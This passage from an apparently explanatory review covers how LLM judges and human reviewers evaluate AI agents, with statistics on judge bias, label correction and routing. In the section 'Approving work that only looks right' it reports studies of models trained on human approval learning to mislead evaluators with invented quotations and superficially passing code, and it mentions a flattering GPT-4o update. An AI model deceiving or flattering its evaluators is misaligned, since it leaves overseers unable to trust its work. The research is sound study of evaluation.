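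| Rewrite one answer in an emotional tone | 17 and 30 | 29 to 38 |

Position bias, the best known of these biases, has almost gone. Newer judges penalize padding instead of rewarding it, which makes them less accurate when the longer answer is better. Tone has a very large effect. The median 2026 judge picked the better answer to mathematics and science questions 97 percent of the time, but only 30 percent after the researchers had that answer rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. Adding an invented citation to the better answer cut accuracy from 67 to 31 percent, while adding one to the worse answer raised it to 89 percent. Testing citations only on worse answers would therefore have made the judges' distrust of them look like skill.

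Some of the changed verdicts may be reasonable. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the emotional versions and may have made them less clear, and clarity was one of the differences between the better and worse answers. It is also sensible to distrust an invented citation. Still, a judge with these habits could mark down a correct refund decision because the agent's reply to an upset customer sounded too emotional.

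Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. They cost about one thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 LLM judges but were more biased, and all eight were sensitive to the order of the answers. In most tests, verdicts given with low confidence were more likely to change. About 30 percent of those below 60 percent confidence changed, compared with 3 percent of those above 90 percent. But an emotional tone or a citation in the better answer overturned even confident verdicts. If LLM judges behave the same way, a shop that sends only the least confident cases to its reviewers will miss these errors, so it also needs the random sample.

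These tests left out self-preference, which *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. The evidence on it is mixed. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found it in judges that handle images as well as text. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), preferences between model families varied, and judges did not uniformly prefer their own. Most judges in that study favoured longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones, so a developer can't assume that a bias measured in one judge applies to another. Using a different model as the critic may help. In *ACT as Human* (2025), criticism from another model worked better than self-criticism for a data-labelling system.

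A panel of different models seems like a natural remedy, but it only removes errors that the judges don't share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. He estimated the number of independent votes in the panel as

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

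where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 9/4.13, or about 2.2 votes. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 questions, whereas independent judges would have done this less than once. The panel scored 72.0 percent and its best member 71.8. On a second set of questions the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points.

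Using the same formula, Kohli calculated that panels of ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. The comparison probably favors people, since their majority view defined the right answer. The models were also from 2025 or earlier, and the tasks were much simpler than judging an agent's work.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human and LLM ratings of the same samples of model behaviour, and found a bias that the LLM judges shared and people did not. The LLM ratings tended to match the models' questionnaire answers about themselves, while the human ratings did not. Ratings of wordiness had a correlation with text length of 0.87 for the LLM judges and 0.44 for people. Adding more LLM judges or reversing the order of the answers would not remove a bias like this.

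### Faults that users point out

People who use chatbots often correct them in passing, with remarks such as "I said Tuesday, not Thursday". Earlier research had found these remarks too noisy to help much in improving a model. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, suspected that the remarks were useful and that the evaluation was the problem.

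They began with faults they had planted. They took 500 difficult questions, on subjects such as programming, mathematics and logic, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Gemini 3 Flash then inserted a fault into each answer in four different ways, which produced 2,000 faulty answers:

- Causality inversion swaps a cause and its effect, so that a rise in interest rates brings about inflation instead of responding to it.
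- Crucial omission removes an essential detail. In one example, a command that should delete inactive accounts deletes all of them.
- Entity swap replaces a name, number or software library with a related but wrong one.
- Logic reversal flips a condition, so that an installation goes ahead only if the user is not an administrator.

Gemini 3 Flash also wrote a short, casual complaint about each fault, like one a user might type. An "improver" model then revised the faulty answer twice, once with the complaint and once with only an instruction to improve the answer. The improvers were a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the complaint and checked whether each revision had repaired the fault.

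For the second part, the researchers took 1,000 cases from a public collection of real conversations. A model picked out users' complaints and kept only those that would apply to anyone asking the same question. If a user asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan, the model would drop that complaint because it is a personal preference.

| Improver and data | Repaired without feedback | Repaired with feedback |
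|---|---|---|
| Large model, planted faults | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Large model, real conversations | 70% | 89% |
| Small model, planted faults | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Small model, real conversations | 26% | 53% |

Feedback helped in every case, and it helped the small model most. (The paper's text and tables disagree about the small model on planted faults. The tables give 49.2 and 80.8 percent, which is still a gain of more than 30 points.)

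Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared the two revisions side by side, a test that many improvement loops use. It did not see the complaint. For the large improver, Gemini preferred the revision made without feedback more often than the one made with it, by 37.8 to 27.2 percent on planted faults and by 55.4 to 32.5 percent on real conversations. The rest were ties. Some of those choices may have been right, since both revisions had often repaired the fault and one could be better in other ways.

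Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked only at cases where the revision made with feedback had repaired the fault and the other had not. For the large improver, the judge chose the repaired answer in 54.6 percent of 205 cases with planted faults and 34 percent of 215 cases with real ones. For the small improver, it did so in 80.9 percent of cases with planted faults and 54 percent of cases with real ones.

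When an original answer and its copy differed only in the planted faults, the judge chose the original at least 96 percent of the time. Two full revisions differ in many ways, however. Those made without feedback contained more changes of style and fewer of substance, and the judge seems to have favored the changes of style.

A model also seems to have trouble judging repairs it couldn't have made. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions, it was right 87.7 percent of the time on questions where it could repair the fault unaided, and 72.2 percent of the time on questions where it had needed feedback. An automated loop that accepts changes by side-by-side comparison would therefore throw away many of the repairs that the agent could not have made by itself.

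The experiment has several limits. The model that wrote the complaints had planted the faults, so every complaint was correct and to the point, unlike many real ones. With real conversations, the check tested only whether a revision did what the user had asked, which favors revisions written with the request in view. The researchers compared this check with human checkers using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.81 on planted faults but only 0.24 on real conversations, from 63 usable cases. The results on planted faults are therefore fairly solid, but the real-conversation figures, including the 34 percent, are rough.

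### What people can supply

A complaint is one form of human feedback. The table shows how a reviewer at the online shop might use each of the main forms to respond to the refund agent's work.

| Form | Example | What it conveys | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Wrong decision" | Whether one piece of work is acceptable | Reading the case |
| Preference | "Reply B is better than reply A" | Which of two is better, though both may be bad | Reading two pieces of work |
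| Correction | "Approve this refund" | The right result in one case | Working out the answer |
| Explanation | "The tracking stopped at the depot, so the parcel is lost" | A reason that may apply to similar cases | Working out the reason and writing it down |
| Rule | "Treat a parcel as lost after ten days without a tracking scan" | What to do in all such cases | Knowledge of many cases, and authority to set policy |

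A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, so whoever improves the agent has to guess what was wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested how much more detail helps by giving a large and a small model three kinds of complaint. Saying only that the work was wrong raised the repair rate by about 3 points for the large model and 10 for the small one. Naming the problem raised it by 6 and 17 points, and supplying the fix raised it by 9 and 32. The bare label probably helped because it led the models to look for a real fault instead of polishing the style.

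Preferences are useful when people can tell which of two replies is better but couldn't give either one a meaningful score. Developers can also use them to train a reward model, as InstructGPT's developers did. But a preference doesn't show whether the better reply was good enough to send.

One rule can settle thousands of cases, and a mistake in it can affect them all, as with the eligibility rule that left out lost parcels. A hired annotator can label a refusal under such a rule as wrong, but usually has no authority to rewrite the rule. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) recommends that experts put most of their effort into written criteria. The experts decide what information a good answer must contain, and a model only checks whether each item is there.

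Human judgment is expensive in all of these forms. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), evaluators had up to three minutes to judge an answer about a story, and earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for an incorrect one. At those rates, 1,000 judgments cost between $1,500 and $3,000. Lukassen and colleagues (2026) paid between $0.31 and $7.28 per 1,000 judgments from LLM judges, so the human evaluators cost at least 200 times as much. LLM judges also needed 96 percent less time than experts in a study of clinical documents cited in *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026).

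### Where human judgment goes wrong

People often disagree with one another. Kohli sampled 1,000 questions, each answered by 100 people, and at least 80 of the 100 agreed on only 179 of them. He had deliberately included many contested questions, so this rate isn't typical, but a majority label would have hidden the disagreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of the major papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of training used for InstructGPT, don't report how well their annotators agree.

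One person's judgments can also be inconsistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some annotations don't express a preference. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from the wording. In two sets of RLHF data, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict for 18.6 percent of prompts on whether content was harmful, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent ratings leaned in one direction, so collecting more of them would not have averaged out the error.

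Standards can also shift during the work. The nugget-annotation paper describes criteria drift, in which annotators refine their idea of a good answer as they see more examples, so their early and late labels follow different standards. For the refund reviewers, drift might even be a sign of learning. They might realize at the fortieth lost-parcel claim, for example, that they should have approved the third. The shop would then have to relabel the earlier cases.

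Fatigue has a similar effect on the data. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for rare double jumps and found that they missed more of them after the first half hour. Reviewing refund decisions is more varied, but 200 reviews still take 20 hours, and errors are rare if the agent is good. The shop could measure the problem by adding a few already reviewed cases to the end of each session and counting how many verdicts change.

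Even alert reviewers can notice only what their expertise allows. Don-Yehiya and colleagues employed two annotators, one a specialist in code and mathematics, but the pair still marked 16 of 110 planted cases as outside their knowledge. The annotators also could not guarantee that a revision had introduced no new errors. The researchers tried having people compare whole revisions side by side, but gave up because it was too difficult. There is therefore no human score to compare with the judge's 54.6 percent, and people might have done no better.

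Human evaluators were also more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, according to an analysis of Anthropic's preference data described in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). Models trained on such preferences learn to flatter. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively flattering.

### Approving work that only looks right

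Training on human approval could also teach a model to hide its errors. Wen and colleagues tested this by training one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs, using rewards meant to imitate human approval. People then judged work the models produced before and after training. For the stories, 35 evaluators had three minutes per answer. For the programs, 10 computing and engineering students had ten minutes each and could run their own tests.

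Evaluators' approval of the models' work rose by 6 to 14 points across three experiments, while the share of correct work barely changed. Evaluators accepted 41 to 47 percent of wrong answers about stories before the models were trained and 65 to 70 percent afterwards. Their acceptance of wrong programs rose from 30 to 48 percent. The trained story model supported wrong answers with invented or selective quotations. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few simple tests an evaluator was likely to try but failed harder ones.

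A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on how the models came to do this. They read the code and found that it cut the stories off so early that about 86 to 88 percent of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model never saw the story. The trained model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and could learn little except how to sound convincing. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of their design, but their paper had not mentioned this.

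Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the three experiments with the full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and the model no longer gained reward while getting worse at the task. When they kept the new model but cut the stories again, it learned very little, though it still didn't exploit the reward model. They did not rerun the human study or the programming experiment, where the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

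The original paper is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training on human approval makes models misleading. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that the incentive exists, and they note that optimising for users' approval has had this effect in real products. Their criticism also doesn't apply to the evaluators' results before the contested training, when paid, experienced people accepted more than two in five wrong answers about stories and nearly a third of wrong programs. The refund reviewers, who have six minutes for each decision, may also approve many that only look reasonable.

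### Showing reviewers a model's opinion

If people miss faults because they are short of time, a model could show them where to look. OpenAI researchers reported in 2022 that model-written criticism helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. In 2024 the company tested CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code. Evaluators preferred its criticism to that of human reviewers 63 percent of the time on naturally occurring errors in ChatGPT's code. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than the model did alone, and caught about as many real bugs.

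Those results are encouraging, but they don't show that criticism helps against work optimised to look right. Wen and colleagues point out that few studies of assisted evaluation have tested it on subtle, misleading errors. Given Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results, a critic from the same model family as the agent may well miss the faults that the agent couldn't repair by itself.

Showing reviewers a finished verdict is riskier than showing them a possible fault to check. People tend to stay close to the first plausible answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of crowdworkers who received label suggestions from an LLM, raises the concern that they will confirm plausible labels that differ significantly from those they would have chosen. According to *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), an earlier experiment found that incorrect labels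 filled in by a model can lower human accuracy. The nugget-annotation paper calls this danger rubber-stamping, in which people under time pressure trust the model instead of checking it.

Anchoring can also distort the shop's estimate of its own error rate. Suppose the agent gets 10 of 100 randomly chosen decisions wrong, and the LLM judge has approved all 100. Reviewers working alone might catch eight of the errors. If they see the judge's approval first, they might catch only four, and the shop would estimate an error rate of 4% instead of 8%. The shop couldn't detect this from its records, which would show the same agreement whether reviewers had read carefully or been anchored by the judge.

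The shop can avoid this by having reviewers record a verdict before they see the judge's. Reviewers could then read the judge's criticism and revise their verdict, and the shop would keep both versions. The first verdicts give an estimate free of the judge's influence. The revisions show how often the criticism led reviewers to a real fault and how often it led them to abandon a correct verdict. Collecting two verdicts takes more time per case, so it makes most sense for the random sample, where the shop needs an unbiased count.

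## Dividing the labelling between language models and people

A team that can get LLM feedback on every case, but human review on only a few, has to choose which cases people review. It can draw them at random and use the human labels to correct the LLM judge's scores. It can pick the cases where the judge's scores are least certain. Or it can train a router, a program that predicts where a human label will help most. Random samples are good for measuring how well the agent is doing, while the other two methods are mainly useful for finding errors and getting better training data.

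### Correcting the judge with a random sample

Suppose the shop's LLM judge reads all 10,000 refund decisions from a bad month and passes 80 percent of them. If the judge is too lenient, that figure is too high, and having it read more decisions won't correct the error. The reviewers therefore check 200 randomly chosen decisions without seeing the judge's verdicts.

| | Reviewer passes | Reviewer fails | Total |
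|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 138 | 24 | 162 |
| Judge fails | 6 | 32 | 38 |
| Total | 144 | 56 | 200 |

The reviewers passed 144 of the 200, or 72 percent. The shop could stop there and ignore the judge, but a method called prediction-powered inference gets a more precise estimate from the same reviews. Let H be 1 if the reviewer passes a decision and 0 if not, and let J be the same for the judge. The estimate is the judge's average on all N cases plus the average difference between reviewer and judge on the n labelled ones:

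corrected rate = mean of J (all cases) + mean of (H − J) (labelled cases).

H − J is −1 for the 24 decisions that only the judge passed, +1 for the 6 that only the reviewer passed, and 0 for the rest. It averages −18/200, or −9 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 80 − 9 = 71 percent.

The judge's bias cancels out because, on average, the formula gives E[J] + E[H] − E[J] = E[H], the rate the reviewers would have found by checking every case. This is true however bad the judge is, provided the labelled cases are a random sample.

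A good judge makes the estimate more precise. Its variance is approximately

Var(J)/N + Var(H − J)/n.

The first term is 0.16/10,000, which is tiny. For the second, the human and judge labels disagreed on 15 percent of the sample, so Var(H − J) is 0.15 − 0.09², or about 0.142, and dividing by 200 gives 0.00071. The standard error is the square root of the sum, about 2.7 points. With human labels alone, it would be √(0.72 × 0.28/200), or about 3.2 points. The shop would need about 278 human labels to reach 2.7 points without the judge, so the judge saves about 78 labels, or nearly eight hours of reviewing. The 95 percent range runs from about 66 to 76 percent, which excludes the judge's figure of 80 percent.

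If the judge and the reviewers disagreed much more often, the correction would add more noise than it removed. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe a standard remedy, which is to take a weighted average of the corrected rate and the plain human rate. The best weight on the corrected rate is

λ = Cov(H, J) / ((1 + n/N) · Var(J)).

In the example, λ is about 0.68. The estimate becomes 71.3 percent, the standard error falls to about 2.5 points, and the judge now adds as much precision as about 113 extra labels would. With the best λ, the result is never less precise than human labels alone. In practice, the shop has to estimate λ from the same 200 cases. This adds a little error, but could add a lot with only 20 or 30 labels.

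### Why a judge rarely saves more than half the labels

However many cases the judge reads, it can multiply the value of each human label by at most

τ = 1/(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the reviewers'. In the refund example ρ² is about 0.37, so τ is 1.58, and the 200 reviews can never be worth more than about 316. Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method can beat this limit if it uses only the pass-or-fail scores and a random sample of labels.

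They then showed that ρ² can be at most one half when the agent is at least as good at its job as the judge is at judging, so τ is at most 2. They sum this up in their subtitle, "LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data".

For example, suppose an agent gets 98 of 100 cases right, and a judge flags four cases, including both failures. The judge is then wrong as often as the agent, twice in 100 cases. Half of its flags are false alarms, and the shop still needs people to find out which ones. This is close to the best case, with τ at about 1.96.

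Let b be the agent's true success rate and e the share of cases the judge labels wrongly. The average of the correction, H − J, lies between −e and e, so Var(H − J) is at least e(1 − e). Human labels have variance b(1 − b). If the judge is wrong at least as often as the agent fails, but no more than half the time, then e(1 − e) is at least b(1 − b). The correction then varies at least as much as the human labels, so the plain version of the method saves no labels.

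The weighted version can still save some. Since Var(H − J) = Var(H) + Var(J) − 2Cov(H, J), the inequality means that Cov(H, J)/Var(J) is at most ½. Cov(H, J)/Var(H) is at most 1, because it equals the judge's pass rate on good work minus its pass rate on bad work. If the judge's verdicts are positively correlated with the reviewers', both ratios are positive, so their product, ρ², is at most ½.

The limit of two holds only if the judge is no more accurate than the agent. It can be higher when checking a task is much easier than doing it. A judge that makes a fraction ε of the agent's errors has a limit of 2/ε. The refund judge errs on 15 percent of decisions and the agent on 28 percent, so the limit is about 3.7, though the actual correlation allows only 1.58. A judge that reports probabilities instead of verdicts also does somewhat better, but the limit of two still holds for the weighted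 method.

In experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, the factor stayed below two in almost every comparison. The clear exceptions came when leading models judged a much weaker one. Those models date from 2024, but the proof depends only on how the judge compares with the agent.

This is a problem for an improvement loop because the judge becomes less useful as the agent improves. If the refund agent improved from 72 to 90 percent and the judge still agreed with reviewers 85 percent of the time, the limit of two would apply. A judge can help more when the agent often fails. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), agents that operate phone apps succeeded on 53 percent of attempts, and the best judge matched the human verdict on 90.9 percent. If that judge's errors were split evenly between passing failed attempts and failing successful ones, each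 human label would be worth about three.

A high rate of agreement can be misleading. If an agent succeeds 90 percent of the time and a judge passes 90 percent of cases at random, the judge will agree with reviewers 82 percent of the time while providing no information about which cases succeeded. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with real models in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. They used a different correction, which estimates how often the judge passes right and wrong answers and uses those rates to adjust its overall pass rate. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, only 6 of 56 pairs of judge and judged model needed fewer human labels than a plain random audit. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 84 percent of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it as a judge would have required four times as many human labels as using no judge. Their method lacks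 the weight λ, which would have protected against such losses.

The correction also goes out of date when the agent changes. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested three LLM judges on the work of 35 coding agents, using 250 repair tasks with test suites that determined whether each repair was correct. The more capable the agent, the more of its failed repairs the judges accepted. Correcting the judges' scores for a new version with error rates measured on the old one raised the average error in comparing the two versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The shop therefore needs new random labels for each version of the refund agent that it wants to measure.

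Even with new labels, adding a judge saved little labelling. If people labelled both versions' work on 80 tasks, the judge narrowed the range of uncertainty by only 5 percent, about as much as labelling nine more tasks would. Two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the judge has few differences to detect.

### Sending people the cases where the judge is unsure

If the shop mainly wants to find and fix errors, a random sample wastes reviewers' time, since most of the decisions they check will be fine. Uncertainty sampling sends them the cases where the judge is least certain. If the judge assigns probability p to its decision being right, a common measure of uncertainty is the entropy, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. *AURA* (Zhang and Hung, 2026) refines this method for judges that compare two answers by updating an estimate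 of how far to trust the judge as human verdicts come in. ARIA, mentioned earlier, also queries a person when it is uncertain.

The judge's confidence doesn't have to be accurate for this to work, but the judge does have to make more errors when it is unsure than when it is confident. Choi and colleagues found that judges usually did, although their stated confidence was often much too high. On questions with images, all eight models they tested were overconfident, one by almost 60 points. Some errors don't change the judge's confidence, such as those that an emotional tone caused in the judges Lukassen and colleagues tested.

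Labels chosen this way can't simply be averaged to estimate the error rate. In the mixed loop described at the start, the shop's reviewers see the 100 least confident decisions and 100 drawn at random from the other 9,900. Suppose they overturn 40 of the first group and 10 of the second. The simple average is 50 out of 200, or 25 percent. But each decision in the second group represents 99 of the 9,900, so the estimated number of errors is 40 + 990 = 1,030, or 10.3 percent of the month's decisions.

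Grouping cases by confidence and then sampling at random within each group can give a more precise estimate than a plain random sample. With 200 labels, Choi and colleagues estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy with a typical error of 2.5 points when each group's share of the labels matched its share of the cases. A plain random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points. Giving every group the same number of labels led to an error of 4.6 points, because it used labels on groups with very few cases.

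For measurement, the best plan is to make the chance of reviewing a case proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the reviewer will pass it. A case at 50 percent should then be reviewed only 2.3 times as often as one at 95 percent. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that learns these chances as labels arrive. The system keeps every chance above zero and weights each label by one divided by its chance of review, so a label from a rarely reviewed group counts for more. On people's preferences between chatbots, it needed about 870 human labels to narrow the range of uncertainty to 10 points, compared with about 1,100 for the best rival method. The range stays valid even if the team checks it continually and stops collecting labels as soon as it is narrow enough.

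Other methods aim to limit undetected errors. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes one that uses a judge's confidence to choose chatbot answers for review. It aims to miss no more than a chosen share of the answers that a person would call unsafe. On a set of 7,040 answers, with GPT-5.4 as the judge, the share missed was close to the target.

### Training a router

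Uncertainty can show where the judge may be wrong, but not whether correcting the error would help. Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preferences*, trained a router to predict that benefit. They collected about 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers with both human and LLM preferences, and trained reward models on many mixtures of the two kinds of preference. They used the results to fit a model that predicts how well a mixture will work from the features of the prompts that people label. The router picks the mixture predicted to work best.

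Reward models trained on the chosen mixtures did 7 to 13 percent better on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, than those trained on only human or only LLM labels. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. Someone must label thousands of cases twice before the method saves any work. However, the router also worked on other datasets.

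RLTHF, from Microsoft and the University of California, Los Angeles, needs no such collection. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, set it up as follows:

1. An LLM says which answer in each pair is better.
2. A reward model trains on those labels. It then scores every pair by Δ, the reward of the answer labelled better minus the reward of the answer labelled worse.
3. A large positive Δ means that the label fits the general pattern, so the system keeps it. A strongly negative Δ suggests a mistake, and the system reverses the label automatically. People label the doubtful pairs next to that group.
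4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the LLM labels that look safe. The doubtful ones are left out, and the process repeats.

They tested it on HH-RLHF, a collection of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, and on TL;DR, which has summaries of Reddit posts. People labelled 6 percent of the first set and 7 percent of the second. The reward model's accuracy on new pairs reached 89.6 and 88.0 percent, while GPT-4o's labels were 74.7 and 78.8 percent accurate. Chatbots trained on the resulting data also did well, and the table shows how often an LLM judge preferred their answers to the starting model's.

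| Source of the preference labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with the same number of human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The improvement depended on how the labels were used as well as which pairs were chosen. In a version that started with GPT-4o mini's labels on HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from 75.0 to 87.7 percent over five rounds. It ended at 75.7 percent without human labels, and at 75.8 percent when human labels were added but not repeated and the doubtful LLM labels were kept. Several thousand corrections apparently make little difference when they are mixed into a much larger set of LLM labels, many of them wrong.

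The results are probably too favourable. The "human" labels came from existing datasets, and no one labelled anything during the experiment. Xu and colleagues had first trained a reward model on these labels and reversed the 20 to 25 percent that conflicted with its predictions, because the originals contain many mistakes. The reversed labels did produce better chatbots. But the experiment then tested a method based on a reward model against labels cleaned with another reward model, and real reviewers would be less consistent.

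A more recent router works during training by trial and error. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models on maths problems without answers. The model solved each problem several times, and the majority answer served as the correct one. This worked at first and then collapsed, because wrong majorities taught the model to be wrong more often. The researchers then used the true answers to 20 percent of the problems.

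They measured the value of a true answer by how much it would change the training signal. This value is the distance ‖A − Ã‖, where A is the list of rewards for the model's attempts, scored against the true answer and rescaled relative to one another, and Ã is the same list computed from the majority answer. The distance is zero when the majority is right. It can't be computed before the true answer is known, so two small classifiers predict it.

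With an 8-billion-parameter model, the router averaged 43.6 percent on six sets of competition problems. Using every true answer gave 44.6, and choosing the 20 percent at random gave 35.5. Choosing the most uncertain problems was only slightly better than random, at 36.9. Much of the router's advantage came from discarding unreliable problems that it didn't get answers for, which the other methods kept. The router even beat a version that chose problems using the exact value of ‖A − Ã‖ but kept the rest. This agrees with the RLTHF result that bad machine labels can cancel out good human ones.

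These routers chose labels for chatbot answers, summaries and maths problems. There is less evidence for work that agents do over many steps. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a router that an online retailer uses in production, but it handles labelling jobs, which take a single step. Each job gets a quick model answer, a slower model answer with reasoning, or a human verdict, and the human verdicts help improve the prompts and rules. *Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents with tools, but its controller decides when the agent should act and when it should hand over to a person, not which finished work people should label.

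### Errors that never reach a person

Suppose the refund agent refuses customers whose parcels never came, and the judge, applying the same eligibility rule, marks the refusals correct with high confidence. Uncertainty sampling will not select these cases because the judge's confidence is high. A trained router may also miss them, because it learns from signals such as the judge's confidence and existing labels. Reviewers could therefore keep checking doubtful cases without finding the problem.

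Such errors can easily outnumber those among the doubtful decisions. Even if all 100 of a month's least confident decisions were wrong, and only 5 percent of the other 9,900 were, the confident group would contain 495 of the 595 errors.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes ten cases in which people found that a customer service agent had committed to an action too early. Two LLM judges passed all ten, while the benchmark's automatic scoring failed them all. A system that called in a person only when the two judges disagreed would have shown reviewers none of these cases. For *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of human opinions on LLM judges, annotators reviewed only those agent runs in which at least one of three judges had flagged an error. This saved a lot of work, but the dataset can't show how often all three judges missed an error.

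Adding different judges helps less than it seems to, as Kohli's panel of nine showed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different type of model, built for making decisions, and that passing doubtful cases from one type to the other gave only small gains. Researchers disagree about whether using judges from different companies helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one.

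A random sample can find these errors because it doesn't depend on any model's output, but it can still miss rare ones. If an error affects a share f of cases, the chance of seeing it at least once in n random reviews is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With 100 reviews, the shop has a 63 percent chance of seeing an error that affects 1 in 100 decisions, and with 200 reviews, an 87 percent chance. For an error that affects 1 in 1,000 decisions, 200 reviews give only an 18 percent chance.

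A small random sample can also make labels look more accurate than they are. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), two experts checked an LLM's work on clinical trial documents. They confirmed 35 of the 40 items with the lowest confidence and all 24 items in a random sample of the rest. The design is sound, but even with 24 out of 24 correct, the error rate could still be as high as about 12 percent. In RLTHF, people check an even smaller share of the confident labels, looking at less than 0.1 percent of the pairs to make sure the LLM has broadly understood the task.

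### Labels, explanations and other open questions

Nobody has a good way to compare the value of an explanation with that of a label. Prediction-powered inference can use only labels. An explanation can improve the agent directly, as experiments by Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest, and can also improve the judge, but there is no formula for calculating either gain.

As a rough example, suppose the shop's reviewers take four minutes to give a verdict, or six to give a verdict with a reason. In 20 hours they can produce 300 bare verdicts or 200 with reasons. With the judge from the table, the standard error is about 2.2 points for the 300 bare verdicts and 2.7 for the 200 with reasons. For 200 verdicts to match the precision of 300 the next month, adding the reasons to the judge's prompt would have to make it catch half of the bad decisions it used to pass. Any improvement in the agent would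 be an additional benefit. The shop would have to check the new judge on held-out cases.

It is also unclear whether people should label the hard cases. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduced a family of reward models, did the opposite of uncertainty sampling. Its annotators started with pairs that had a clear right answer and discarded pairs they couldn't decide. A reviewer's label is valuable if the judge is unsure because it lacks knowledge that the reviewer has. But if the judge is unsure because the shop has never decided what to do with such customers, a hired reviewer's label is little better than a guess.

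All these methods treat the human label as correct, though reviewers make mistakes and may now get their verdicts from a model. Skywork's annotators, for example, were allowed to consult LLMs. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) treats a label's accuracy as depending on the annotator's effort, and so on how the annotator is paid. If reviewers copy a model's answer on the cases they find tedious, H and J will agree more often, and the formula will give a smaller standard error even as the labels get worse. The shop could check for this by mixing in decisions that the owner has already settled and that language models are known to get wrong.

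## Mixed loops compared with automated ones

Several companies have used mixed loops, and their agents improved. It is harder to say how much of the improvement depended on people, because most of the published tests have no automated loop for comparison. The test of ARIA at TikTok Pay includes automated agents, but ARIA's experts supplied information those agents couldn't get.

### ARIA, an agent that asks experts

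Payment companies have to check whether new customers are on lists of people under sanctions, accused of fraud or holding political office. Software finds similar names, and then someone has to decide whether the customer and the listed person are the same. This is difficult because spellings vary, birth dates are often incomplete and the rules keep changing. TikTok Pay, which has more than 150 million monthly users, used to leave these decisions entirely to human reviewers. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time With Human-In-The-Loop Guidance*, describe ARIA, the agent it now uses. ARIA handles each case as follows:

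1. It retrieves relevant rules and past cases from its memory, decides whether the two people match, and writes down its reasons.
2. It answers a fixed list of questions about its own decision, such as what it has assumed and whether it knows the company's policy on this kind of case.
3. It uses the answers to rate its confidence as high, moderate or low.
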